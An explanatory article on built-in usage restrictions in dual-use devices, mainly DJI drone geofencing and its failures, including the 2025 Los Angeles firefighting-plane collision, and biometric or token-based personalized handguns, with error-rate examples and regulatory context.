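# Embedded usage restrictions in dual-use autonomous hardware and how they fail

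## What an embedded usage restriction is made of

For more than a decade, drones from DJI, the Chinese company behind the popular Phantom quadcopter, would not take off beside the runway of a major airport. A pistol from the American company Biofire works similarly. It checks the fingerprint and face of whoever picks it up before unlocking. CBS News reported that Biofire designed it as a home-defense gun that children cannot use.

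Both machines carry an embedded usage restriction, a limit built into a device that stops its user from doing something the device could otherwise do. A Phantom has the power to cross a runway, and its maker added something to prevent it, whereas a toy drone too weak to cross one has no such restriction. Makers add these restrictions to dual-use machines, which have both lawful, useful applications and seriously harmful ones, because they cannot tell at the point of sale how each buyer will use the machine. The idea is older than drones. In *Lex Machina*, a study of rules enforced by design, Gavaghan (2017) lists wheel-locks on shopping trolleys, speed limiters on heavy goods vehicles, and cars that will not start until the driver passes a breath test.

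*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses the similar term "usage restrictions" for measures that make it difficult or impossible to use an AI system for specific purposes, and "user restrictions" for limits on who can access the system. It cites drones with preset boundaries as a case where society already limits a capability in advance instead of punishing its abuse. A physical device can have either kind of limit, since the drone is restricted by place and the pistol by person.

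### One take-off, part by part

An embedded usage restriction has five parts: a rule, a check, a block, protection against alteration, and a procedure for exceptions. Suppose that in 2018 a pilot sets a DJI drone on the grass 200 metres from the end of a runway and commands it to take off.

The rule specifies what the device must not do, and when. For this runway, DJI's *Airport GEO Zones* sets a no-fly rectangle 1.2 km wide that extends 3 km past each end of the tarmac. Such a rectangle is a geofence, a boundary on a map that a device compares with its own position. DJI wanted to prevent drones from colliding with airliners, but the rule forbids being inside the rectangle because a drone can detect that. The rule therefore doesn't always match the actual risk of a collision.

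The next part is the check, which determines whether the rule applies. *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) describes it as a comparison of the drone's GPS location with a map of no-fly zones. GPS is the American satellite positioning system. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its location, and a receiver converts the signal's travel time into a distance. Distances to four satellites are enough to solve for latitude, longitude, height and the receiver's clock error. The receiver sends nothing back. The signals are faint when they reach the ground, and a roof can block them. Reception is good on open grass by a runway, and the drone computes a position well inside the rectangle.

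The block then stops the action. The pilot's controls send commands to the firmware, the software stored in a device that runs its hardware, and the firmware sets the motor speeds. Because the check came back positive, the firmware does not carry out the take-off command. If the drone had approached from outside, it would have slowed down and hovered at the boundary. Personalized firearms, which are designed to fire only for authorized users, also combine a check with a block. *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies* (Greene, 2013), written for the US National Institute of Justice, describes an authentication mechanism that operates a blocking mechanism.

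Our pilot might try to load altered firmware with the rectangle removed. Tamper protection is whatever prevents this, usually signed software. Before releasing a firmware file, the maker uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file, then attaches the signature to it. The device holds a matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot produce one. If anyone changes even one character of the file, the verification fails and the device does not install it. A signature proves that the software came from the maker, but not that the code is free of mistakes. It also does not authenticate what the device receives from outside, such as the satellite signals that the location check depends on.

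Finally, the pilot may have a good reason to fly in a restricted zone. Leswing's example is an airline that wants to inspect its own fleet by drone. DJI offered unlocks, approved exceptions that lift a restriction for a given user, place or time. DJI's *Unlock Flyzone Sample* (2024), written for software developers, describes how the user applies for a licence, downloads it and loads it onto the one aircraft whose serial number it carries. The licence is valid for a set period, and on some professional models an unlock lapses when the drone restarts. An exception therefore needs its own rule and check, as well as someone with the authority to grant it. DJI held that authority for the strictest drone zones. The owner of a Biofire pistol decides who else can use it and, as Gizmodo reported, adds or removes "trusted users" while the gun sits in its dock.

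New Jersey law, as reproduced by the gun-violence prevention group Giffords, defines a personalized handgun by a permanent feature that "cannot be deactivated" and that makes the gun "reasonably resistant" to firing unless the owner or another authorized user activates it. This definition covers most of the parts of an embedded restriction, including the rule, check, block and tamper protection, though the block need not make unauthorized firing impossible.

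### Laws, warnings, contracts and broadcasts

Several other instruments aim at the same conduct and are easy to confuse with a restriction. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, the legal scholar Rich (2013) distinguishes ordinary criminal law, which tells people that they "shouldn't" do something, from a built-in structure that makes it so that they "can't". A camera at a traffic light deters drivers from running it by catching those who do. A device that senses the red light and applies the brakes stops the car regardless of what the driver decides.

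Rich uses the term "impossibility structures" only for measures that governments impose on everyone alike. This excludes a householder's lock, as well as an alcohol interlock that a court orders for one convicted driver, because a judicial finding about that person justifies the burden. Embedded usage restrictions are a wider category that includes measures private companies choose to adopt, such as DJI's no-fly blocks. DJI pointed out in January 2025 that regulators had gone more than a decade without mandating geofencing. The company's map also had no legal force, and DJI cautioned that its boundaries might differ from the official ones, so the blocks could stop a lawful flight or fail to stop an unlawful one.

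A warning differs from a restriction in that it leaves the choice with the user. In DJI's warning zones, the pilot pressed "Confirm" and flew. DJI's "authorization zones" are harder to classify, because the drone stayed grounded by default but any pilot with a verified account could lift the block without asking anyone. They differed from warning zones mainly in that pilots had to give up their anonymity, since verification in 2015 required a phone number or a credit card. DJI has since maintained that its whole system was always "an educational - not an enforcement - tool", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that it kept drones from taking off.

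Terms of service are promises, so a company that relies on them has to discover a breach and then act on it. Gavaghan recalls the notices that universities used to hang over photocopiers, telling users how much they could lawfully copy. Those limits depended on users' compliance, whereas sellers of electronic books can now enforce their limits in the software.

Remote ID broadcasts a drone's identity and position in flight. DJI compares it to a license plate. It helps the police find the pilot after the drone has taken off, but it doesn't prevent the flight either.

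### Whom the restriction serves

A no-fly block protects airline passengers by preventing a flight the drone's owner wants to make. Its designers therefore have to plan for an owner who tries to defeat it, with the drone in hand and as much time as the owner cares to spend. This differs from a phone's passcode, which mainly has to withstand a stranger with a stolen handset. The passcode protects the phone's owner, who sets it, keeps it switched on and complains when it breaks.

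The person using a device may also not be its owner. The wheel-lock on a shopping trolley serves the shop that owns the trolley by restricting the shopper who has only borrowed it.

Personalized firearms do some of both. Greene lists the situations that researchers had in mind: a child finds the gun, a thief sells it on, or a suspect seizes a police officer's weapon. In each case, the owner and the public want the same thing. But Popular Science's *Startup claims biometric scanning can make a 'secure' gun* notes that the gun's original owner carries out the vast majority of firearm suicides, and that owners also commit nearly all the domestic homicides linked to guns in the home. A pistol that recognizes its owner will fire in those cases without malfunctioning, because its rule only stops other people from firing it. The New Jersey definition does restrict the owner in one way, because it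 requires a feature that nobody can deactivate, even an owner who has come to distrust the electronics and wants an ordinary gun back.

The same block can help or obstruct an operator, depending on what the operator intends. DJI (2025) described the original purpose of its geofencing as keeping operators from "unintentionally flying in restricted airspace". Keeping the drone on the ground helps a pilot who has misread the map, but it gives a pilot who wants footage of the runway a reason to remove the block.

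### Five ways of failing

The check can miss a forbidden use. According to DJI's own description of its zones, a drone without a satellite signal could fly into a Restricted Zone and would land only once the signal returned. Designers have to decide what a device does when the evidence it checks is missing. Grounding every drone without a signal would have closed this gap, but it would also have stopped people from flying in warehouses and living rooms. Some guns unlock in the presence of a token, such as a ring or wristband, so an unauthorized person who picks up both can shoot. Scientific American observes that people who keep a gun at home for protection are likely to store it with the token to save time during a break-in.

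A false block is the opposite error, in which a restriction stops a use that is lawful or that it was not meant to stop. American drone pilots could get instant official approval for many flights near airports through an automated system, but DJI says they then had to apply to the company and wait for a manual review, as did public safety agencies on lifesaving work. DJI was defending its decision to drop the blocks and gave no count of the delays, but the mechanism is clear. Gavaghan reports a more serious worry from Britain's Automobile Association, that a car unable to exceed the speed limit might prevent its driver from accelerating to avoid a head-on collision. Rich adds that a restriction may burden everybody in order to separate lawful from unlawful uses, as when an alcohol interlock requires sober drivers to take a breath test too.

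Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to weigh caught misuses against false blocks, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It multiplies two ratios:

$$\left[\frac{\text{misuses}}{\text{uses}}\times\frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average value of a use}}\right]\times\left[\frac{\text{share of misuses caught}}{\text{share of uses wrongly caught}}\times\frac{\text{average effect on misuses}}{\text{average effect on uses}}\right]$$

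A result above 1 favors the restriction. (The paper's verbal definition of the second bracket inverts the fraction; the equation is the version that fits its argument.) In an invented example, pilots attempt 10,000 flights near an airport in a year, 100 of them dangerous, and the block stops 95% of the dangerous flights and 5% of the harmless ones. It prevents 95 dangerous flights and 495 harmless ones, so it is worthwhile if a dangerous flight does more than about five times as much harm as a harmless one does good. That condition is easy to meet when an airliner is at risk. If only 10 of the 10,000 flights are dangerous, a block with the same accuracy is worthwhile only if a dangerous flight does more than fifty times as much harm as a harmless one does good.

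Circumvention also reduces a restriction's net benefit. It is any act by a user, other than an approved unlock, that stops a restriction from working on a device that has it. If the people who intend harm are also the most willing to circumvent the restriction, its average effect on misuses falls while the number of false blocks stays the same. The effort required varies enormously. Anderljung and Hazell expect that users with full access to an AI model could disable most built-in measures, and report that the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion was trivial to remove. A drone's owner has full access to the hardware, though signed firmware makes the software harder to change.

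In substitution, the user switches to a device that lacks the restriction. In 2015, 71% of US government approvals for commercial drone use involved DJI hardware, so a rule in DJI's firmware reached a large part of the market. But Leswing found that smaller makers such as Hexo supported geofencing in principle and had not fully built it in. For a personalized pistol, the substitute is any ordinary pistol. Better engineering of the restricted device doesn't prevent substitution, and may encourage it if it makes the device more annoying to own.

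Withdrawal happens when the maker or the legislature removes the restriction. In the 1970s American regulators briefly required new cars to have an interlock that prevented driving without a fastened seatbelt. Rich recounts that after a public outcry, including charges of "Big Brotherism", Congress forbade the Department of Transportation to require the device. DJI turned its American no-fly blocks into warnings from 13 January 2025, which put "the onus on pilots" (PetaPixel, *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely*, 2025). That November DJI began doing the same in all its remaining markets and scheduled its unlock request service to end in early 2026 (DJI, 2025). Circumvention frees one device at a time and usually takes its owner some effort, whereas pilots could remove the American blocks just by connecting the flight app to the internet and pressing "Update".

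## How drone no-fly firmware checked location

DJI put its first no-fly zones into its drones in 2013, when shops sold capable quadcopters to anyone and there were few formal rules for flying them. The zones surrounded airports, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). They did not yet include Washington. Early on 26 January 2015, a small drone, apparently a DJI Phantom, flew low over the White House grounds and crashed there. The pilot was a government employee who had reportedly been drinking, as Kedmey wrote in *Drone maker disables flights over Washington D.C. after White House crash* (2015).

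DJI announced new firmware within days. The company's statement, in sUAS News' *DJI Announces Mandatory Firmware Update* (2015), describes a no-fly zone with a 25 km radius around downtown Washington. The US civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), already restricted drone flights there, so the firmware added a technical block to an existing legal ban. DJI also planned to add zones at more than 10,000 airports and to stop its drones from crossing national borders. It had already intended to add the Washington zone, but the crash "pushed up DJI's timetable", according to The Robot Report. A geofence is good at preventing this kind of accident, since the pilot seems to have been careless rather than determined to fly there.

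The early zones were rigid, and pilots complained of being blocked near airports whether or not they had permission to fly there. On 17 November 2015, DJI (2015) announced a replacement, Geospatial Environment Online (GEO), which added temporary restrictions and let pilots lift some of the blocks themselves. After a public beta, GEO became part of DJI's ordinary flight app in July 2016 (RoboticsTomorrow, *DJI GO App Now Includes GEO Geofencing System*, 2016).

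### From satellite fix to stopped motors

The check started with a database of zones. DJI took its airspace data from AirMap, a Californian company that collects it from aviation authorities and other government agencies. GEO's map included airports, prohibited airspace, national security sites and, for the first time, prisons and power plants. Each zone had a boundary and a class that determined the drone's response. DJI delivered the map through updates to the drone's firmware and the flight app on the pilot's phone.

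Next, the drone's satellite receiver computes a position, and software compares it with the boundaries. Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd (2021), in *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, describe the usual geometric tests. The simplest uses a circle. The software computes the distance *d* from the drone to the circle's centre, and the drone is inside if *d* is less than the radius. Because the Earth is round, the distance between two points comes from the haversine formula, which Azeem, Tareen and Ullah (2026), in *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing*, use in a prototype:

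$$d = 2R\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\Delta\phi}{2}+\cos\phi_A\cos\phi_B\sin^2\frac{\Delta\lambda}{2}}$$

Here *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. The two latitudes are φ<sub>A</sub> and φ<sub>B</sub>, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. For a drone due north of the centre, the formula reduces to about 111 km per degree of latitude. A Phantom 0.2 degrees north of the Washington zone's centre is therefore 22 km away and inside the zone. At 0.25 degrees it is almost 28 km away and can take off.

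Circles are quick to test but fit badly around long, thin places. The runway rectangle that DJI used in 2018 was 1.2 km wide and, for a 3 km runway, 9 km long. The smallest circle that contains it covers six times as much ground. For a rectangle or any other polygon, the software can draw a straight line outward from the drone and count the edges it crosses. If the number is odd, the drone is inside. With a rectangle, a line from inside crosses one edge, while a line from outside crosses either none or two.

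The firmware's response depends on the type of zone and where the drone is. In a warning zone, the pilot only gets a message. In a no-fly zone, the firmware keeps a grounded drone's motors off and stops an approaching drone at the edge. A drone already flying inside the zone lands by itself, according to DJI's description in Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. During the descent, the pilot can still move it sideways to avoid a pond or a crowd, but cannot make it climb. Vagal and colleagues note that some other manufacturers' systems cut the rotors instead, so the drone falls on whatever is below.

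### Who could lift a block

GEO had three classes of zone. A protected wildlife area might be a warning zone. The area around an airport was an authorization zone, which any pilot with a verified account could unlock. Washington was a restricted zone, which no one could unlock.

The unlock was free and temporary. DJI did not check whether the pilot had permission to fly there, and it told its customers, "Making sure that you are authorized is your responsibility."

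For most airports, the 2015 system interrupted the pilot, which would alert anyone who had come too close by mistake, and created a record that would make anyone who went ahead anyway easier to trace. It did not try to separate lawful flights from unlawful ones. DJI said it would not store the card or phone number that verified an account, but its verification partner could supply the number behind an unlock at a particular place and time if investigators compelled disclosure.

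Brendan Schulman, the DJI vice president who led the work, said that "in most instances, strict geofencing is the wrong approach for this technology". GEO added new kinds of zones, but DJI expected it to let pilots with verified accounts fly in more places than before, including inside buildings near airports.

### How early the boundary has to act

A moving drone can't stop the moment it reaches a line on a map. The firmware has to start braking earlier, and the distance depends on the drone's speed *v*, its braking *a*, the delay *t* before braking begins, and the possible error *e* in its position:

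$$\text{margin} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + vt + e$$

Suppose a drone is flying at 15 m/s and can slow down by 3 m/s every second. (These inputs, like the delay and position error below, are illustrative and do not describe a particular DJI model.) It stops in five seconds, covering 37.5 m at an average speed of 7.5 m/s. If braking starts half a second after the drone reaches the trigger point, it travels another 7.5 m. Its true position may also be 10 m closer to the boundary than the computed one, which brings the total to 55 m.

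Measured values can divide the margin quite differently. Azeem and colleagues found a position error below 2 m in their prototype and a delay of just over a second, almost all of it spent waiting for a GPS receiver that updated once a second. At 15 m/s, a drone travels 15.5 m during that delay. Adding 2 m for the error and the same braking distance again gives 55 m. The match is a coincidence, but it suggests that a faster receiver can help as much as a more accurate one. The geometric test also takes time, about 0.27 seconds for a polygon on the low-cost drone that Vagal and colleagues built, or 4 m of flight at this speed.

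Speed matters most because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 m/s, the example drone needs 175 m to stop. Azeem and colleagues avoid a sudden stop by lowering the permitted speed in proportion to the remaining distance over the last kilometre before the boundary, though they tested this method only in simulation. It also slows every lawful flight within that kilometre.

A margin adds little to the area of a zone 50 km across, but it can greatly enlarge the zone around a small site. If a prison occupies a square 200 m on each side, moving every side out by 55 m makes the square 310 m across and more than doubles its area. In a city the extra ground may include homes and businesses, and Vagal and colleagues warn that neighbouring buffers can interfere with flights unrelated to the protected sites.

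### Missing zones and missing signals

Some owners altered their firmware, but the check could also miss a forbidden flight on an unmodified drone if its map was out of date. DJI described its Washington update as mandatory, yet Kedmey reported that most owners did not have to install it and would miss only later features if they declined. A Phantom 2 with the old firmware could compute its position on the White House lawn correctly and still find no restricted zone there.

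Coverage was also uneven. At launch, GEO worked only in North America and Europe. DJI's list of supported drones included the Phantom 3 and Inspire 1 but not the Phantom 2, for which DJI had written the Washington firmware ten months earlier. Even newer drones in covered countries could lack restrictions at sensitive sites. DroneDJ reported that a pilot's DJI Mavic 3 Pro encountered no flight restrictions at Cape Canaveral, where it photographed munitions bunkers and a submarine wharf. A site missing from the map could explain this, though other explanations are possible.

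The comparison also requires the drone's position. In the earlier example, a drone enters a restricted zone without a satellite signal and lands only when the signal returns, so the block can take effect late. Vagal and colleagues also list faulty receivers, bad weather and malfunctioning motors as causes of failure. Bad weather or a malfunctioning motor may prevent the drone from staying outside the zone even when the software detects the boundary correctly.

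Temporary restrictions were harder still, because the FAA closes airspace at short notice for wildfires, stadium events and official travel, and a map installed at the factory can't include these closures. Leswing wrote in a 2015 article that GEO would prevent flights over a forest fire. DJI was more cautious in its answers to customers. It promised "live guidance" when the user had an internet connection, and said it was still "working on an approach" for pilots without one at the flight location.

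*As Wildfire Season Continues to Heat up, Interior Partners with Industry* describes how AirMap took fire locations directly from the US Department of the Interior's incident database and passed them to drone pilots through GEO. This made warnings available sooner after a fire started, but a pilot's phone still had to be online to receive them. The department was worried about drones because firefighting aircraft fly low and slow through smoke while their pilots are busy lining up the next water drop.

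### The Los Angeles collision

On 9 January 2025, two days after the Palisades Fire broke out in Los Angeles, game developer Peter Akemann launched a DJI drone from the top floor of a parking structure in Santa Monica. His lawyer later said he wanted to know whether a friend's house had burned down. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), he flew it at least 2,500 metres toward the fire and lost sight of it. The drone then hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting plane on loan from Quebec with two people aboard, and made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in its left wing.

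The plane landed safely. All aerial firefighting stopped for 30 minutes while officials confirmed there were no other drones in the area, according to NBC San Diego's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires*, and the Super Scooper was out of service for four days. The FAA had already closed the airspace to drones. DJI's no-fly blocks in the US were also still in place, and the company began replacing them with warnings four days later.

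The geofence didn't stop the flight. Akemann's lawyers blamed "the failure of that feature", on which they said he had relied, in a statement quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *Man agrees to plead guilty in drone collision with Super Scooper* (2025). They were arguing for a lighter sentence, and the statement contains no technical evidence of a malfunction. The drone weighed less than 250 grams, but its size doesn't explain why the geofence didn't stop it, since Engadget reports that GEO covered such models.

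DJI said its software would not have stopped anyone from flying over a temporary no-fly zone unless the drone had first downloaded the updated list of restrictions, according to The Verge's *The drone pilot who took out an LA firefighting plane pleads guilty*. Hunterbrook Media quotes the trade site DroneXL saying the same. Both accounts describe how the system worked in general, and neither establishes what was on Akemann's drone that day. The Justice Department's account does not mention the geofence.

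No block kept the drone away from the plane, most likely because the drone had no zone for the fire. The fire was two days old, so a drone last updated before 7 January could not have had a boundary for it. DJI had an obvious interest in an explanation in which the customer had missed a step, but the explanation fits what the company had told customers about temporary restrictions in 2015. If it is right, the device worked as designed, but the pilot's trust in it was still misplaced.

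NBC San Diego reported 168 drone incursions over the Palisades and Eaton fires within a few days, all before DJI changed its software. The state fire agency had counted 125 over wildfires from 2018 to 2024. These figures show that geofencing failed to stop many flights. They can't be used to calculate its success rate, because they don't separate DJI's drones from other makes and nobody counted the pilots who gave up when their motors would not start.

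Akemann pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft. In September 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison followed by 30 days of home detention, according to ABC7's *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks* (2025). He also had to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution for the repairs and the rent Los Angeles County had paid for a plane it could not use. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) adds that prosecutors had asked for 30 days, and that the judge thought prison necessary to deter others.

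In December 2025 the lawyer for a pilot in Oregon who had violated another temporary restriction offered a defence similar to Akemann's, telling the court that his client believed the drone would not operate inside a restricted area (Haub (2025), in *Sentencing Letter*). Defendants have good reason to say such things, but pilots may still learn from a block that usually works to treat a successful take-off as permission to fly. A drone whose outdated map lacks a restriction will take off just as it would in clear airspace.

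### Pilots with permission who still had to wait

The map also blocked lawful flights. DJI based its airport zones on Annex 14, a standard of the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization. Annex 14 covers airport design, including the space around runways that should stay free of obstacles, whereas the FAA's maps show where a pilot legally needs clearance. DJI acknowledged in 2025 that its zones did not always match the FAA's maps, which left pilots unsure where they could fly.

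Even with accurate zone shapes, the firmware would still have blocked pilots who had FAA clearance, because the drone had no way to receive the FAA's approval. In the strictest zones, it stayed grounded until DJI had finished its own manual review. In an interview with The Verge, reported by DroneXL (2025), DJI's head of global policy, Adam Welsh, said that about half of America's urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so even a roof inspection often needed approval from both the FAA and DJI. The figure probably overstates the problem, since the strictest blocks covered only part of that airspace and pilots could unlock the authorization zones themselves.

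DJI kept staff on duty day and night to process unlock requests. Wayne Baker, the company's director of public safety integration, recalled a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when there was no time to go through the permissions. DJI had no documented case of such a delay causing a death, and cited its record of more than 1,000 rescues with drones since 2013. That record is good evidence that drones save people, but it is of little use for judging how often waiting for an unlock delayed a rescue.

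The delay would have been a bigger problem for rescue teams than for roof inspectors. An inspector usually knows the address days ahead and can apply early. A rescue team learns where it has to fly when the call comes in, so it was difficult to arrange an unlock in advance, because DJI granted each one for one aircraft, one place and a fixed period.

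## How personalized firearms recognize an authorized user

A personalized firearm has to identify a person, whereas a drone's no-fly check compares the drone's position with a boundary. The firearm's firing mechanism stays blocked until the check recognizes an authorized user, which has to happen in the moment between the user gripping the gun and pulling the trigger.

### From the grip to the firing pin

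Greene describes one example, a pistol that Colt developed in the late 1990s. A switch in the grip closed when someone held the gun, which then sent a signal to a transceiver on the user's wrist. The transceiver sent back a code, and a processor compared it with a short list of authorized codes. If the code matched, a miniature motor moved a bar out of the trigger's path. This took half a second, twice as long as Colt wanted. Test firing damaged parts of the blocking mechanism, so Colt never measured the gun's reliability.

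Other gunmakers also struggled to fit electronics into a pistol. Smith & Wesson received almost $3.7 million from the US government between 2000 and 2005, planned 50 prototypes and delivered two. FN Manufacturing got further with a pistol that responded to a ring. Its three prototypes fired 1,500 rounds with one mechanical incident, but the authorization system behaved erratically. Blunt force could also override the blocking pin, so an unauthorized person could fire the gun even if the ring worked correctly.

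Biofire replaced the mechanical linkage that connects the trigger to the firing pin in an ordinary pistol with a circuit, so its gun has no separate blocking part. Its founder, Kai Kloepfer, explained the design to a Massachusetts commission in *Guest Testimony of Kai Kloepfer* (2025). When the user pulls the trigger, the electronics determine in less than a millisecond whether to fire, based on whether they have recognized the user. Kloepfer argues that this makes tampering harder because there is no lock to take out, and removing the electronics would leave the gun unable to fire.

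The gun also has to lock again when the user lets go. Safe Gun Technology, a company in Georgia, built a prototype shotgun that stayed armed while a hand pressed on the grip and disarmed if the pressure stopped for more than a second. Biofire's pistol has infrared sensors in the grip for the same purpose, so the owner doesn't have to keep a finger on the fingerprint reader, according to SHOT Business' *Biofire Debuts Smart Gun* (2023). After the first match, these sensors only have to detect that the hand is still there.

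Kloepfer calls this automatic relocking the core safety feature. It addresses the problem that first drew government researchers to the technology. According to Greene's account of FBI data, 182 American police officers died from 1979 to 1992 when an adversary shot them with their own or a colleague's service weapon, about 16% of all officers killed in those years.

### What a ring, a code, a finger and a face prove

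A radio token shows only that the token is near the gun, because it sends the same code whoever is holding the gun. The usual token is a passive tag, which has no battery and uses power supplied over a short distance by the gun's reader to send back its code. Tokens work through gloves and don't depend on the condition of the user's skin.

Some personalized firearms unlock when a ring or watch is nearby, and a longer range makes it easier for someone other than the owner to fire them. A shotgun that iGun Technology developed in 1998 responded to a ring within two inches of the stock, so the hand wearing the ring had to be more or less on the gun. The German company Armatix paired its iP1 pistol with a watch that worked at up to 10 inches. New Jersey's attorney general concluded in 2014, in a statement quoted by Bitdefender, that anyone could fire the pistol within that distance of the watch.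 During a struggle over the gun, the owner's wrist could easily be that close.

A PIN shows only that the user knows a number, which the owner can share or a child can learn by watching. The Massachusetts Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology's *Final Report* (2025) notes that three-quarters of school shooters used a gun belonging to a family member. The person it is most important to block may therefore live with the owner and have months to learn the code or find the ring that unlocks the gun.

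Fingerprints and faces are harder to borrow. The sensor takes an image, and software scores how closely it resembles the images stored when the owner set up the gun. The gun unlocks if the score exceeds a threshold, so the image only has to be similar enough, whereas a PIN or a token's code must be exactly right. *Biofire's Fire-By-Wire 9mm Smart Gun*, by Luke C., describes a pistol with a fingerprint reader in the grip and a face sensor at the rear of the slide, where it faces whoever is aiming.

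Researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology tried using pressure sensors to recognize people by how they squeeze the grip. The approach is attractive because the user doesn't have to do anything extra. The institute had about $4 million in federal money for it, but by 2013 Greene had found no evidence that anyone had validated the method.

### Rejecting the owner, accepting a stranger

A false block on a personalized firearm is called a false rejection and occurs when the gun stays locked for an authorized user. The opposite error, a false acceptance, occurs when the gun unlocks for someone else. Designers can trade one error for the other by adjusting the match threshold. A stricter threshold lets fewer strangers unlock the gun, but the owner has to retry more often.

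Adding a second sensor changes how often a gun rejects its owner and how often it accepts a stranger, and the effect depends on how the designer combines the two sensors. Suppose, using invented rates, that a fingerprint sensor rejects the owner 2% of the time and accepts a stranger 0.1% of the time, and that a face sensor rejects the owner 3% of the time and accepts a stranger 0.2% of the time. Suppose also that the sensors' errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

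If either sensor may unlock the gun, the owner is out of luck only when both fail. A stranger needs to get past just one:

$$\text{false rejection}=0.02\times0.03=0.0006=0.06\%$$

$$\text{false acceptance}=1-(0.999\times0.998)\approx0.003=0.3\%$$

If the gun requires both, the owner has to pass two checks and a stranger has to fool both:

$$\text{false rejection}=1-(0.98\times0.97)\approx0.049=4.9\%$$

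$$\text{false acceptance}=0.001\times0.002=0.000002=0.0002\%$$

If either sensor can unlock the gun, it fails to unlock for its owner 6 times in 10,000 attempts and unlocks for a stranger 30 times in 10,000. If both sensors must recognize the user, the gun almost never unlocks for a stranger, but it fails to unlock for its owner 494 times in 10,000, or nearly once in every twenty attempts, and few people would buy such a gun for self-defense. Biofire's pistol unlocks as soon as either sensor recognizes the user.

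The assumption of independence can fail in real conditions. In replies published by The Truth About Guns, Biofire said that face recognition will unlock the gun if the owner is wearing gloves, and the fingerprint reader will unlock it if the owner is wearing a mask. This is a good reason to have two different sensors, but an owner wearing gloves has only one that works, which raises the false rejection rate in the example from 0.06% to 3%.

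The combined false rejection rate rises when one situation disables both sensors. Someone who runs in from the rain at night may have wet hands and be standing in the dark. Suppose this happens in one of every hundred attempts, and both sensors always fail when it does. The sensors can still have average false rejection rates of 2% and 3%, but together they reject the owner slightly more than 1% of the time, about seventeen times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Kloepfer maintains that Biofire's face recognition, which uses infrared, works well in the dark. If so, wet hands and darkness wouldn't disable both of that gun's sensors, though wearing a mask and gloves together might.

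Averages can also hide differences between people. A 2% false rejection rate could mean that every owner has to try again once in fifty attempts, or that one owner in fifty has fingertips too worn for the reader ever to recognize.

The risk of a false match also rises with the number of stored fingerprints, so an owner who enrols a large family gives a stranger more chances to match. Lodestar's LNK9, a pistol launched in March 2026, holds up to 50 fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market*. If a stranger's finger had a 0.1% chance of matching each one, and the comparisons were independent, a full memory would give the stranger almost a 5% chance of matching at least one. Lodestar's actual false-match rate may be far lower.

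These error rates apply to people who just pick up the gun, and a determined attacker can do much better. In 2017 a hacker known as Plore showed that he could fire the Armatix iP1 without its watch, stop it from firing for someone wearing the watch, and defeat the lock itself. Bitdefender reports that defeating the lock took $15 of materials, for a gun priced at $1,500. Plore concluded that "misplaced trust is worse than no trust at all", since an owner who trusts the lock may leave the gun where others can reach it.

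### The pistols of 2026

Maryland requires its Handgun Roster Board to report every year on personalized handguns, and for most of two decades the board had little to describe. Its *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026), published in July, lists three pistols on sale in the United States.

| Pistol | How it recognizes the user | Price | Status in Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint or face | From $1,499 | Approved in December 2024 |
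| Lodestar LNK9 | Fingerprint or PIN | $994.99 | Application pending in July 2026 |
| Free State Sentry | Radio ring | $1,895 to $3,495 | Not submitted |

None of the three companies has disclosed its sales. The Board believes that few people own these guns and notes that no major manufacturer has announced plans to make one. It approved Biofire's pistol over some members' objections, but says the approval meant only that the gun met the state's rules for sale and was not an endorsement of the technology.

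The Sentry's simpler method can suit a particular job. In April 2026 its maker, Free State Firearms of Kansas, announced that a sheriff's office in Texas was using the pistol while transporting prisoners. A deputy can wear the ring for a whole shift, and the gun is supposed to stay locked if a prisoner gets hold of it. The Board says the ring does not provide "robust personalization", but a deputy may only need the gun to distinguish a hand with the ring from one without it, provided that the ring's range is short.

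Reliability is at the top of the Board's list of concerns. Adding electronics, or even extra mechanical parts, creates new ways for a gun to fail when someone's life depends on it. In *Lodestar’s Fingerprint-Activated LNK9 Handgun Boosts Security without Compromising Privacy* (2026), Lodestar's co-founder Ginger Chandler responds that the company built its safeguards into "a proven platform" and that the LNK9 is "as secure as it is reliable". Building on a proven pistol is sensible, but its record doesn't cover the electronics Lodestar added. The PIN addresses the concern more specifically by giving an owner with wet fingers another way to unlock the gun, although anyone who has learned the code can use it too.

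The Board is concerned that batteries can run down or catch fire. Biofire says its battery lasts for months, while Lodestar recommends charging the LNK9 every day. The owner can switch on a "deep sleep" mode that extends the LNK9's battery life to five days. But a gun for home defense may lie untouched for a year, so the LNK9 needs to be kept on its charging station.

The Board also worries that someone could tamper with the electronics and remove the restriction or, worse, make the gun fire automatically. Mechanical blocks are no safer from tampering, since the Board observes that users can bypass some of them by removing or modifying parts. SHOT Business repeats Biofire's claim that modifying its pistol to get around the biometrics is "impossible", but no public test supports a claim that strong. Kloepfer's testimony is more useful because it gives reasons. He cites the electronic trigger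 and the absence of Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or any other radio. Having no radio rules out a remote attack, but not an attack by someone with physical access to the gun.

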